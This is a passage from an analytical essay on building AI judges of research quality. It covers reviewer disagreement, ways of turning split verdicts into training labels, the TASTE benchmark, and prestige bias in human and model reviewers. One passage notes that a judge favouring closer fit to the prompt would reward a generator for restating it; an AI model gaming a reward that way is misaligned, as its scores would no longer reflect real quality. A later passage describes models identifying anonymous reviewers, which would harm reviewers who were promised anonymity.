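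Different cut-offs probably explain only part of the gap between 0.307 and 0.047. Noise in the ratings also lowers exact agreement. If two editors' underlying opinions correlated at 0.3 and they used the same cut-offs to divide the pitches into quarters, kappa would still be only about 0.10. Differences in strictness may explain why the observed kappa is lower still, but most of the gap would exist without them. Even 0.307 is low, though the pitches left out methods and results, so the editors had less information than they would at work.

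NIH reviewing provides more direct evidence of differing standards. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, simulated the agency's process and concluded that the outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research in it. In *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison article about the study, Pier says the team was surprised to find that each reviewer was consistent in turning a number of weaknesses into a score, but that reviewers differed in how they did it, so three weaknesses might mean a 2 to one reviewer and a 5 to another.

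GRPO uses only how drafts compare with one another, so the relevant figure is the ordinal one, which is more encouraging than the kappa. A judge should probably learn from comparisons made by the same reviewer, in the few datasets that identify who gave each score.

### Wine and creativity

None of these studies asked a reviewer to judge the same work twice. Hesselberg and colleagues use three terms from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors: *level noise* is one person's general harshness, *pattern noise* is a person's particular reaction to particular cases, and *occasion noise* is the difference between the same person's judgments on different days. Peer review studies mostly can't separate pattern noise from occasion noise.

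Wine competitions can test whether judges agree with themselves, because the judges do not know what is in each glass. Robert Hodgson, a retired professor and winemaker, tested judges at the California State Fair from 2005 to 2008 by having three of the 30 samples in a flight poured from the same bottle. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a Major U.S. Wine Competition* (2008) reports that about 10% of judges kept all three samples within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine anything from bronze to gold. Differences between judges in school or taste can't explain that inconsistency, since each judge was contradicting his or her own scores.

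It is hard to say how far this finding about wine tasting applies to reviewing. Tasting 30 wines tires the palate more than reading three proposals tires a reviewer, and a paper contains arguments that a reviewer can check. But a reviewer's opinion of the same work probably still varies somewhat from one occasion to another, and that variation is useless to a judge.

Experts seem to agree more in research on creativity. In *Social Psychology of Creativity: A Consensual Assessment Technique* (1982), the psychologist Teresa Amabile proposed measuring creativity by asking people who know a field to rate a set of products independently. The judges get no definition of creativity and compare products made for the same task, such as collages from identical materials or short poems of a fixed form. Studies that use the technique commonly report reliabilities between 0.7 and 0.9.

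But those figures describe the average of a whole panel, so they aren't comparable to the ICCs near 0.2 for grants, which describe one reviewer. If a panel of ten has a reliability of 0.8, the typical correlation between two of its members is about 0.29, the same as the Norwegian Cancer Society gets from its grant reviewers. So artists rating collages may agree no better than scientists rating proposals. The technique uses more judges per work, and more judges would raise the grant figures too.

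### What goes with high agreement

The range of quality among the works affects agreement most, and the effect is partly arithmetic. If the works barely differ, the numerator of the ICC shrinks while reviewers' individual reactions vary as much as before. All 48 NIH proposals in Forscher and colleagues' data eventually won funding, half of them after revision, so the data included no hopeless proposals. Reviewers would almost certainly agree more if they judged every proposal a funder receives.

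Studies often find that reviewers agree more about bad work than good work. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, a study of research funding applications, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding in 81% to 82% of the weaker cases and 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. At NeurIPS in 2021, the other committee reached the same decision for 85% of rejections and 49% of acceptances. At the German medical journal, however, the pattern was reversed, with a second reviewer supporting 84% of recommendations to publish and only 31% of recommendations to reject.

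Rejections were more repeatable than acceptances at NeurIPS, which rejects most papers, while the reverse was true of the German reviewers, who favoured publishing most of theirs. A common verdict will often recur by chance, so these percentages are weak evidence that experts recognise bad work more easily than good work.

A narrow range of quality is a particular problem for training. The eight drafts in a GRPO group come from one generator answering one prompt, so they are likely to differ less than a conference's submissions do. Suppose real differences between works account for 30% of the variance in reviewers' scores at a conference. If the variance from real differences is only a third as large among the drafts and everything else stays the same, that share drops to about 12%. Agreement measured across all of a conference's submissions will therefore overstate how well the same reviewers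 could rank a generator's drafts.

Shared training seems to do less than expected to make reviewers agree. Hesselberg and colleagues found that reviewers chosen for their knowledge of an application's subject disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, the opposite of what the team had predicted before analysing the data. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* found that expertise made no clear difference. Reviewers of the same gender disagreed about 2% less in Norway. Stable habits of individual reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, so replacing a few erratic reviewers would do little to reduce it. All these reviewers were already professionals, so the studies can't show what would happen if amateurs did the work.

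Changing the format of the task may be more promising. Norwegian reviewers who had to examine an application in depth disagreed about 6% less than ordinary panel members. Many people, including Cortes and Lawrence, suggest splitting the overall score into specific questions. But in *Structured peer review*, a pilot at 23 Elsevier journals, at least partial agreement on such questions ranged from 72% for a manuscript's flow and structure down to 52% for its statistics, with 53% for whether the data supported the conclusions. These percentages are not corrected for chance. Whether a deception study's control condition works is the kind of question on which reviewers agreed less.

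Bornmann and colleagues describe an Australian trial with higher reliability. It gave all the proposals in a subdiscipline to the same few expert readers, who were paid a little, instead of spreading them over many reviewers. With about four readers per proposal, reliability reached 0.88, which implies over 0.6 for a single reader, two or three times the usual figure for grants. However, the 0.88 was for ratings of the researchers, and the NIH data suggest that people agree more easily about track records than about plans. The set-up still resembles Amabile's, in that each judge sees all the competitors, and it is close to what a GRPO group would require.

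### Reviewers who look for different things

Bornmann and colleagues cite two researchers who don't regard low agreement as a failure. John Bailar argued that too much agreement is a sign of badly chosen reviewers, some of whom are redundant. An editor who sends the deception proposal to a statistician and to an expert on language models wants two different reports. Liv Langfeldt argues that a panel with low agreement may be highly competent because it represents many views of what good research is.

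Some of the disagreement at NeurIPS does reflect a valuable diversity of views. After the 2021 experiment, the organisers showed senior reviewers the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had reached different decisions. In some cases one committee had found an incorrect proof or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. In others, experts differed about how much a contribution was worth. But 48% of the responses said that the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement, which is hard to describe as diversity of that kind. Only 7% said that the other committee had been right.

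Better reviewing may also help only up to a point. Beygelzimer and colleagues describe a parallel survey in which co-authors, who knew the work as well as anyone could, ranked the papers they had written together. They disagreed about which of two papers was better roughly a third of the time.

Reviewers can agree closely and still judge badly. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that accept papers by the number of references they contain, so that their decisions match perfectly but are worthless. They add that scattered errors may be preferable to consistent ones, which would shut out the same kind of paper every time. A model trained as a judge is very consistent. Gong and colleagues' fine-tuned models had a kappa of 0.50 to 0.60 with one another, over ten times the editors' figure, but they had learned from the same journal placements and would have picked up the same mistakes.

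Low agreement also affects how to read a judge's test results. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) argues that reviewers' disagreement limits how closely any outside system can match them. That limit is higher than the correlation between two reviewers. If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.3, a judge that had learned exactly what reviewers have in common, and none of their individual quirks, would correlate with a single reviewer at the square root of 0.3, or about 0.55.

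## Turning disagreeing verdicts into training labels

A judge needs one target for each work it learns from, and reviewers usually supply several that conflict. Averaging them helps more than the low agreement between individuals might suggest. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of $k$ reviewers' scores, where $r$ is the reliability of one reviewer:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

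For journals, the pooled reliability of 0.34 for a single reviewer implies 0.61 for the mean of three reviewers and 0.84 for the mean of ten. Each extra reviewer adds less than the last, and twenty would reach only 0.91. Many more are needed when each reviewer is less reliable. Three NIH reviewers together had a reliability of 0.2, which implies that it would take 48 to reach 0.8.

The formula assumes that reviewers' errors are independent and similar in size. One reviewer's dislike of a method then tends to offset another's fondness for it, while the opinions they share, and any shared bias, remain in the average. If reviewers influence one another, or paste the paper into the same language model, extra reviews improve the average by less than the formula predicts.

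A judge trained on many works averages out some of the disagreement between reviewers during training. If the budget covers a thousand reviews, training on a thousand proposals with one review each may therefore be better than training on a hundred with ten each. Test sets need cleaner labels, because a wrong label there makes a correct answer count as a mistake.

### Five labels from the same scores

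Suppose three reviewers score two versions of the deception study, proposals A and B, out of ten. The first gives A a 9 and B a 4. The other two slightly prefer B: one gives A a 5 and B a 6, and the other gives A a 4 and B a 5.

Proposal A has the higher average score, 6 to 5, because one reviewer liked it a great deal. Averages use every score, but they mislead when different people reviewed the two proposals and one group was more lenient.

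Proposal B wins the majority vote two to one. How harshly each reviewer marks doesn't affect the result, provided that everyone saw both proposals, but neither does how strongly each reviewer prefers one. If each reviewer independently had a 70% chance of being right, the majority of three would be right 78% of the time.

A filter for wide score gaps would keep only the verdict of the reviewer who scored the proposals five points apart, so A would win again. The idea is that people are less likely to be wrong about large differences than small ones.

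Weighting by confidence keeps every comparison but makes the doubtful ones count for less. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) converts a researcher's stated confidence into a probability $p$ and weights the comparison by $2|p - 0.5|$. A 50% preference gets no weight, a 75% preference gets half and a certain one gets full weight. The paper uses these weights to score its tests, but they could also be used in training.

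The last option is to keep all three votes and train the judge to predict a one-in-three chance that a reviewer prefers A. With the usual training loss, this is equivalent to training on each vote as a separate example. It preserves the disagreement, but three votes are weak evidence of how contested the pair is. Three reviewers split two to one on 75% of evenly matched pairs, but also on 48% of pairs where four-fifths of all reviewers would favour the same proposal.

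Keeping the spread of verdicts seems the best default for training because it discards the least information. But GRPO can undo the benefit. When an unsure judge gives a group of drafts nearly equal scores, GRPO makes the small differences count as much as large ones. Whoever trains the generator would have to skip such groups or reduce their effect.

### How TASTE got from 53% to 77% agreement

Baig and colleagues combined several of these methods to build TASTE, their test of judgment about AI safety research. They started with 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted them, then wrote 80 new proposals for each question. Models, with some human input, graded the proposals over several rounds, leaving three for each of 45 questions.

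Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, judged the resulting 135 proposals. Four of them reviewed the proposals for each question. They first worked alone and had about six minutes to give each proposal an overall score from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (the level of a full-time safety researcher). They also rated their confidence for each question as weak, medium or strong. Then they discussed their disagreements in pairs, for about twelve minutes per question, and revised their scores.

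Each question had two such pairs, so Baig and colleagues could compare a researcher's revised preferences with those of two people who had not been in the conversation. This avoids the problem in the simulated NIH panels, where discussion increased agreement within each panel but not between panels.

| Preferences kept | Agreement with the other pair | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 328 |
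| All, after discussion | 49% | 285 |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% | 70 |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 58 |
| The same, with scores at least 2 points apart | 83% | 18 |
| Final benchmark, including pairs from different questions | 77% | 85 |

Discussion alone didn't help, and confidence alone helped little, since before discussion even weakly held preferences matched the other pair's 56% of the time. Only the combination, at 68%, was clearly above chance, and with 58 comparisons that figure has a margin of error of at least 12 points either way. Some of the improvement may come from people who lowered their confidence when a colleague objected, which would remove contested preferences without correcting them.

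Baig and colleagues also tried averaging each confident researcher's original scores with the discussion partner's. Agreement was 57%, no better than the 59% without averaging, and they conclude that discussion adds something that individual scores lack. That may be true, but this test is weak evidence for it. At such low agreement, by Spearman–Brown logic, averaging in a second opinion would raise 59% only to about 61%, and 44 comparisons are far too few to detect that difference.

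The recorded conversations give a better reason to think discussion is useful. A model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9%, one didn't know about earlier work. A colleague can quickly correct both. But 23% came from different expectations about how techniques or future models would behave, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. Discussion may not resolve these disagreements, and averaging the verdicts would hide them.

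Requiring a two-point gap left very few pairs of proposals that answered the same question. Baig and colleagues therefore also paired proposals that answered different questions, which brought the total to 166 pairs. One proposal appeared in 40 of those pairs, so the team limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs.

Often nobody in the other discussion pairs had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues estimated agreement by drawing a score for each proposal separately, sometimes from two different people, and checking which was higher. This produced the 77%, which could have been between 70% and 82% depending on which pairs the limit removed. They report 83% agreement on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

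### The highest score a judge could get

A judge could in principle score above 77%, because that figure compares one fallible researcher with another. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher picks it with probability $p$, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement $a$ is:

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

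If two researchers agree 77% of the time, each is right about 87% of the time. A judge that always picks the better proposal would match a single researcher's label only when that researcher was right, so it would score about 87% despite making no mistakes.

The same calculation shows why an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without the agreement rate. On the unfiltered preferences, where researchers agreed 53% of the time, a perfect judge would score 62%. A model that scored 60% on them would therefore be close to perfect, but the same score on TASTE's final labels is poor.

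The assumption that both researchers are equally accurate probably does not hold for TASTE, because its labels had to pass the filters for confidence and score gap, while the scores used to check them did not. If the labels were right 95% of the time and the checks 80%, they would also agree in 77% of pairs, but the ceiling would be 95%. Shared errors would lower the ceiling, since researchers who make the same mistake agree without being right.

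### How models did on TASTE

Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest of 19 models, at 60%. The average was 52%, and each score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. If all 19 models had guessed at random on the 92 pairs, the top score would be expected to be about 60%, so the ranking alone is little evidence that any of them could do the task. The evidence for Fable 5 is somewhat better, because it improved from 48% to 60% when allowed to reason for longer.

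General ability did not carry over well to these labels. Opus 5 scored 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%, although Baig and colleagues place both at the frontier on general tests of AI agents.

The results were worst on pairs of proposals for the same question, which is the kind of comparison GRPO needs. Only 18 of the 92 pairs were of this kind. The other researchers agreed with 82% of those labels, but Fable 5 agreed with 31%, and most models were at or below chance. Baig and colleagues had told both the researchers and the models that every proposal answered its question well enough and that they should judge the idea itself. The models still often chose the proposal that fitted the question more closely. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, Fable 5's agreement rose to 47%. Eighteen pairs are too few to establish much, but a judge that favors closer fit would reward a generator for restating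 the prompt.

The humans also had an advantage over the models, because they discussed each question with a colleague before settling on a score. Low scores on TASTE don't show that models lack research judgment in general. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models choose experiments for eight AI research problems and scored the models by the results. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempts with less than half the compute. Unlike TASTE scores, these scores don't depend on anyone's opinion. Models in TasteVal also see the result of each experiment before choosing the next, whereas in TASTE they judge an untried plan.

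### What the filters remove

Four researchers each compared three proposals for each of 45 questions, making 540 pairwise comparisons. Only 19 of these, under 4%, passed TASTE's filters for confidence and score gap. The rest were presumably careless judgments, honest ties and close calls between two decent plans. But a judge scoring drafts from a single generator mostly faces close calls.

*How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, a benchmark from the company Chance AI for judging which of two designs is better made. Wu and colleagues took the majority vote of three experts on 250 pairs and required at least 60% agreement. If every expert picks a side, two of the three always agree, so the threshold excludes nothing. There was little disagreement to exclude anyway. The experts were unanimous on the pairs about books,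 brands and technology, and all five models tested got every one of those pairs right, so those pairs can't show which model has better taste.

Paying for more opinions on a hard pair is an alternative to dropping it, but it is expensive. If each researcher is right 62% of the time, as the unfiltered TASTE figures imply, a majority vote needs nine researchers to be right 77% of the time. Buying that many opinions would still be worthwhile for a few dozen close pairs in a test set, with results reported separately from the easy pairs. For training, low weights or split-vote labels keep the hard pairs in the data at no extra cost.

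### Learning one researcher's taste

A supervisor who values novelty and a colleague who values feasibility may disagree even when both are applying their standards correctly. Pooling verdicts treats every difference between reviewers as error, and the average verdict may reflect a standard that neither reviewer holds. The alternative is to train a judge on one person's choices.

In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two PhD researchers and three AI models each rate the same 2,000 research ideas, five for each of 400 requests. Gu and colleagues trained a separate judge on each rater's scores, then tested how often each judge ranked two ideas for the same request in the same order as a given researcher.

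| Source of the judge's training ratings | Correct on PhD 1's choices | Correct on PhD 2's choices |
|---|---|---|
| PhD 1 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| PhD 2 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| One of three AI models | 54–67% | 46–62% |

Each PhD researcher's own judge did best, but only by 2 and 5 points, so most of what a judge learned from one researcher also worked for the other. The AI models were much worse substitutes, although part of that gap may be because their judges also received a literature review and the human-trained judges did not.

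These accuracies look high compared with the 53% agreement in TASTE. One likely reason is that the five ideas for each request came from five models of very different strength, from the small Qwen3-8B to GPT-5.6 Sol. A judge could do well by recognising the weaker models' ideas, and researchers with quite different tastes would often agree that those ideas were worse.

Gu and colleagues then trained a small generator on each judge. One researcher preferred their own generator's ideas to those of GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the other did so in 17 of 30. Chance could easily produce both results. Neither researcher compared their own generator with the other's, so the experiment can't show whether personalized training made the ideas better suited to each researcher's taste.

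Because rating 2,000 ideas is a lot of work, Fan and colleagues asked seven quantum-algorithm researchers for only 15 comparisons each. A model scores every proposal on six criteria, such as novelty and generality, and a common formula turns those scores into a preference. The starting formula comes from a panel of AI judges with access to evidence that emerged after the research was done. Each researcher's 15 comparisons then adjust the formula's weights and add rules for particular circumstances.

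This method scored 0.693 on ten further comparisons per researcher, and the best rival method scored 0.642. The measure weights choices by confidence and requires the same answer when the two proposals swap places. The common formula scored 0.680 without any personal feedback, so the 15 comparisons added only 0.013. Replacing the common formula with the judge that Tong and colleagues trained on citations lowered the final score to 0.644, so the choice of pool mattered more than the personal adjustment.

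That average hides some sharp conflicts. Two of the seven made opposite choices on the same pairs, so no pooled judge can satisfy both. Personal feedback also helped more when the starting point was weaker. With a smaller model, the score rose unevenly from 0.538 to 0.613 over the 15 comparisons.

A pooled judge with a light personal adjustment therefore seems the sensible starting point. A fully personal judge is worth the work mainly when a single person will decide what to pursue. Showing a model someone's past scores in the prompt is less dependable. When Baig and colleagues added researchers' scores and comments, Kimi K3 rose from 59% to 66%, but Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations often relied on crude rules about which techniques a researcher tended to like.

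A dataset can also mostly reflect one person's judgment by accident. One of TASTE's ten researchers supplied 38 of its 92 labels, because that person most often reported strong confidence and gave widely spaced scores. A laboratory that tuned its models to do well on TASTE would be tuning them largely to that researcher's preferences.

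## Prestige and conformity in expert verdicts

Agreement between reviewers is weak evidence by itself that they are judging quality, because kappa and the ICC also count shared bias as agreement. Averaging reviewers' scores doesn't remove that bias. How much it distorts the verdict depends on how strongly it affects scores compared with the quality that reviewers recognise.

### How shared bias limits an average

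Suppose reviewers' shared opinion of a work has two unrelated parts, its quality and the prestige of its authors. Let $q$ be the fraction of the shared variance that comes from quality, and $r_k$ the reliability of an average of $k$ reviewers under the Spearman–Brown formula. The average then has a correlation of $\sqrt{r_k\,q}$ with quality. The table assumes a single reviewer has a reliability of 0.3.

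| Reviewers | Shared variance all quality | 80% quality, 20% prestige | Half quality, half prestige |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.71 |

Agreement statistics would be identical in all three cases. But when prestige accounts for half of what reviewers' verdicts have in common, even an unlimited number of those reviewers does worse than three unbiased ones.

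Removing a shared bias can lower agreement between reviewers while making their scores more accurate. If the reviewers with the 80/20 split stopped seeing names, and prestige dropped out of their scores, a single reviewer's reliability would fall from 0.30 to about 0.26, because some of their agreement came from prestige. But the correlation between quality and the average of three reviewers' scores would rise from 0.67 to 0.71.

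Something like this may have happened at ICLR, which began hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2018. Information Matters' *does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) compares reviews from before and after the change. It reports that reviewers disagreed more once the names were hidden, and that prestige bias fell less than one might hope. ICLR was growing fast at the time, so the new policy may not be the only cause.

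The table's ceilings may be too low, since well-known authors might do better work on average. If prestige and quality correlated at 0.4, the ceiling for the 80/20 split would be 0.93. A single reviewer, whose own reading is noisy, would then judge better by giving the names that much weight (0.56 instead of 0.51). A judge trained on thousands of verdicts has less need of the names, and they are useless for ranking a generator's drafts, which all have the same author.

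### The same work under different names

In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) report a large test of prestige bias at WSDM, a conference on web search. They split the reviewers at random into two pools. One pool saw the authors' names and affiliations (*single-blind* review) and the other did not (*double-blind* review). Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each pool. Tomkins and his co-authors then tested whether names changed the chance of a favourable score, after adjusting for the double-blind reviewers' scores.

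The odds of a favourable score were 1.63 times as high for papers with a famous author, 1.58 times as high for those from a top university and 2.10 times as high for those from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. These differences would raise a 50% chance of a favourable score to 62%, 61% and 68% respectively. Reviewers who could see authors' names also volunteered to review 22% fewer papers and tended to choose those from top universities and companies.

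A test for prestige bias that adjusts for paper quality using reviewers' scores can report a bias where none exists, as Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019) show in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*. At WSDM, the scores of two double-blind reviewers correlated at only 0.38, which gives their average a reliability of about 0.55. Adjusting for that average removes only a little over half of any real difference in quality between famous authors' papers and others, and the remaining difference looks like favouritism. In simulations with no bias, the false alarm rate could reach 50% or more, instead of the intended 5%.

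Stelmakh and colleagues do not claim that WSDM's reviewers were unbiased. By a rough calculation, this flaw could explain the whole effect of fame only if famous authors' papers were better by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in the double-blind scores, which is a large but not impossible gap.

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, avoided the problem by using a single paper. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with 54,000 citations, wrote it with Sabiou Inoua, his former PhD student, who had 42 citations. Palan, in *What's in a name?*, notes that both worked at Chapman University, so their names differed in fame but not in affiliation. Reviewers for a finance journal received the paper with only Smith's name, only Inoua's name or no author's name.

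| Name on the paper | Reviewers recommending rejection |
|---|---|
| Smith | 23% |
| None | 48% |
| Inoua | 65% |

More people also agreed to review when the invitation named Smith. According to *Pandora's Box*, 38.5% accepted then, against 30.7% when it named no author and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Reviewers who accepted because they admired Smith might have been kinder to him, so the team also randomly assigned the three versions to people whose invitation had named no author. Smith's version still got the highest marks. This is strong evidence that a name can change a verdict, but few pairs of authors differ as much in prestige as these two.

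The most notorious experiment is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. Peters and Ceci (1982), in *Peer-Review Practices of Psychological Journals*, took 12 published articles from prestigious psychology departments and replaced the names of the authors and institutions with invented ones. They then resubmitted each article to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. Editors or reviewers recognised three. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious methodological flaws.

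Nobody resubmitted the articles under their original names, so the rejections have no comparison group. The journals normally turned down about 80% of submissions. At that rate, if second verdicts were unrelated to the first, the journals would reject at least eight of nine articles about 44% of the time, even without prejudice. The findings may also have seemed less new two years later, and an invented affiliation such as the "Northern Plains Center for Research" could strike a reviewer as dubious rather than merely obscure. The experiment is probably better evidence that verdicts are hard to repeat than that prestige decides them.

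Studies of less extreme contrasts in prestige give mixed results. Tomkins and his co-authors summarise a trial by the economist Rebecca Blank, who randomly assigned 1,498 submissions to the *American Economic Review* to single-blind or double-blind review. Authors at middle-ranking institutions did better when reviewers could see their names, while those at the top and bottom saw no significant difference. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, which covers abstracts from a wider range of disciplines, found little evidence of either kind of bias.

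In Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues' *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* (2025), single-blind and double-blind reviewers judged the same 530 conference submissions. Only 40% of the top-rated submissions were the same under both systems, partly because of noise in the ratings. Single-blind reviewers favoured papers with more senior co-authors. They also favoured first authors who were PhD students, which simple deference to status would not predict.

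A very famous author's name clearly influences reviewers, while a somewhat better university may or may not. Labels taken from reviews of papers by authors with middling reputations could therefore be fairly free of prestige bias, but labels for papers by very famous authors deserve the most suspicion.

### Success that builds on itself

Prestige can also accumulate over a career. Fraiberger, Sinatra and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying reputation and success in art*, reconstructed the exhibition histories of about half a million artists. They ranked galleries and museums by their position in a network linking venues that showed the same artists. Of the artists whose first five exhibitions were at high-ranking venues, 39% were still exhibiting ten years after their debut, compared with 14% of those who began at low-ranking ones. Artists who started at prestigious venues were also more likely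 to have access to them for the rest of their careers.

Leading galleries may have picked the better artists. Each artist has only one career, so exhibition histories alone can't show how the same artist would have fared after a different start.

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran the same market several times. They recruited 14,341 people to a website with 48 songs by unknown bands. Some visitors saw only the songs. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

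Seeing the counts made the hits bigger and harder to predict. The song "Lockdown" ranked 26th among visitors who chose independently, but first in one world and 40th in another. Quality still had some influence, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

Citations, exhibition records and prizes all come from a single run of history, and prizes can themselves create later fame. A label built from them therefore includes the effects of early luck. A larger crowd doesn't average out that luck, because everyone in it saw the same counts, so for training it is another shared bias.

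### Reviewers who see other reviewers' scores

Peer reviewers usually form an opinion alone before they learn what others think, but they can still conform afterward. In *Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?*, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019) had 277 faculty members at American medical schools score early-stage research proposals. The team then showed each reviewer scores it had invented and attributed to other anonymous reviewers, and let the reviewer revise the original score.

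Reviewers changed their scores a little under half the time, although they had received only numbers and no new arguments. Very highly cited reviewers revised 24% less often than others, and women revised 13% more often than men, so an average of the revised scores gives more weight to the first opinions of those who revise less. Reviewers also seldom raised very low scores, so a bold proposal that one person hates may gain little from the others' enthusiasm.

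*A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) tested for a more specific effect, in which reviewers follow whoever speaks first. For about 1,500 papers at ICML 2020, the organisers tried to have either the most positive or the most negative reviewer, chosen at random, open the discussion. Herding would have led to more acceptances when the most positive reviewer opened, but the trial found no evidence of this.

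The two results are compatible. The ICML trial tested only the order of speaking. Reviewers may still move towards the majority or a confident colleague regardless of who speaks first, as they may have done in the simulated NIH panels. But the trial suggests that single early comments probably decided few of the outcomes in a conference's records.

### Famous names and model reviewers

Language models are trained on text in which people defer to famous institutions, so they may show the same deference when they review papers. This bias is easier to test for than the human one, because a model can review the same paper thousands of times with no memory of earlier reviews.

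In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had nine models score 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, attaching an invented author to each paper and varying the author's university. In most comparisons, the models gave the same whole-number score either way. Where scores differed, all nine models more often gave the higher score to the version with the higher-ranked university. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, for example, scored that version higher in 25% of comparisons on accepted papers and the other version higher in 7%.

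Rounding hid much of the effect. For seven of the models, the team also calculated an unrounded score by weighting each possible score by the probability the model assigned to it. Ministral 8B's whole-number scores on accepted papers tied 94% of the time, but its unrounded scores favoured the higher-ranked university in 69% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 27%. Those differences could be as small as a hundredth of a point, which would be harmless in a conference decision. But GRPO can turn tiny differences into full-sized advantages, and it works best with the unrounded scores, which carry this bias.

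Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, measured how much an author's affiliation changed GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on papers. They attributed ten published papers to invented authors at Harvard, Stanford or two little-known public universities nearby, and collected 402,500 responses. The less prestigious affiliations lowered quality scores by about 1% when the model acted as editor and 0.6% when it acted as reviewer, and raised the rate at which it recommended rejection from 6.7% to 7.2%. All ten papers were good enough for a leading journal, and affiliation might matter more for borderline work. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025) reports favouritism towards elite institutions and prominent male authors in 8,910 model evaluations of 330 economics papers.

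Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found no sign of prestige bias when two open-weight models reviewed 165 ICLR 2026 papers with no author, a prestigious affiliation or an obscure one. Average scores from Qwen2.5-VL-72B were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38 respectively. But the models' scores also barely depended on the papers themselves. When the models saw the papers without figures, their average scores stayed between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group, from clear rejections, which human reviewers had given 3.4, to clear acceptances, which had received 6.8. With scores this uniform, favouritism had little room to show. The obscure institutions were also fictitious, as in Peters and Ceci's experiment, so the models could not have learned anything about them beforehand.

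Newer models have been tested mainly on a related task, recommending one paper out of ten. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models by swapping the venues, authors and citation counts of high-ranking and low-ranking papers. The models changed 39.2% of their choices, and GPT-5.4 changed the least, at 22.4%. Some of these changes may be random, because the models ran at their default settings, under which the same prompt can give different answers. When the researchers instead gave middling papers inflated credentials, the models chose them only 1.06 times as often as expected by chance, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them slightly less often than chance.

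Telling models to ignore prestige helped only partly. A strong instruction to judge the abstract alone reduced the share of changed choices from 44% to 31%, but it reduced mentions of authority in the models' explanations much more, from 32% to 8%. A judge's stated reasons are therefore a poor check on whether names influenced it. A milder instruction made the three most capable models slightly worse.

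### When hiding names is not enough

Deleting the names is more reliable than asking a model to ignore them, but a strong model may still work out who wrote a text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 could name at least one author of 46% of arXiv papers that appeared after its training data ended, using only the text and no list of candidates. Models did much better with writers they reported knowing well. Anonymity may thus fail most often for famous authors, whose names would bias a verdict most.

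People are poor judges of whether a text is anonymous. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave graduate researchers and Qwen2.5-72B a title, an abstract and five possible authors from the same field. The model picked the right author 42% of the time, while the researchers did worse than guessing, at 11%. A model that can name an author when asked may not use the name when it scores a paper, but leaving the author line blank doesn't guarantee that it won't.

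The same ability can also identify reviewers. Desai and colleagues report that Fable 5.2 named the reviewer behind 55% of 15,000 anonymous ICML 2020 reviews that had never been public. Someone building a judge could use such guesses to group reviews by reviewer and correct for each reviewer's harshness, but doing so would break the promise of anonymity made to the reviewers.

Labels based on journal rank have a deeper problem, which would remain even if no model could recognise anyone. Editors generally know who wrote a submission, and authors with strong reputations may be readier to try the top journals. Where a paper appears can therefore depend on its authors' prestige as well as its quality. A judge that sees only the text learns to predict the sum:

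$$E[\text{rank} \mid \text{text}] = E[\text{quality} \mid \text{text}] + E[\text{prestige effect} \mid \text{text}]$$

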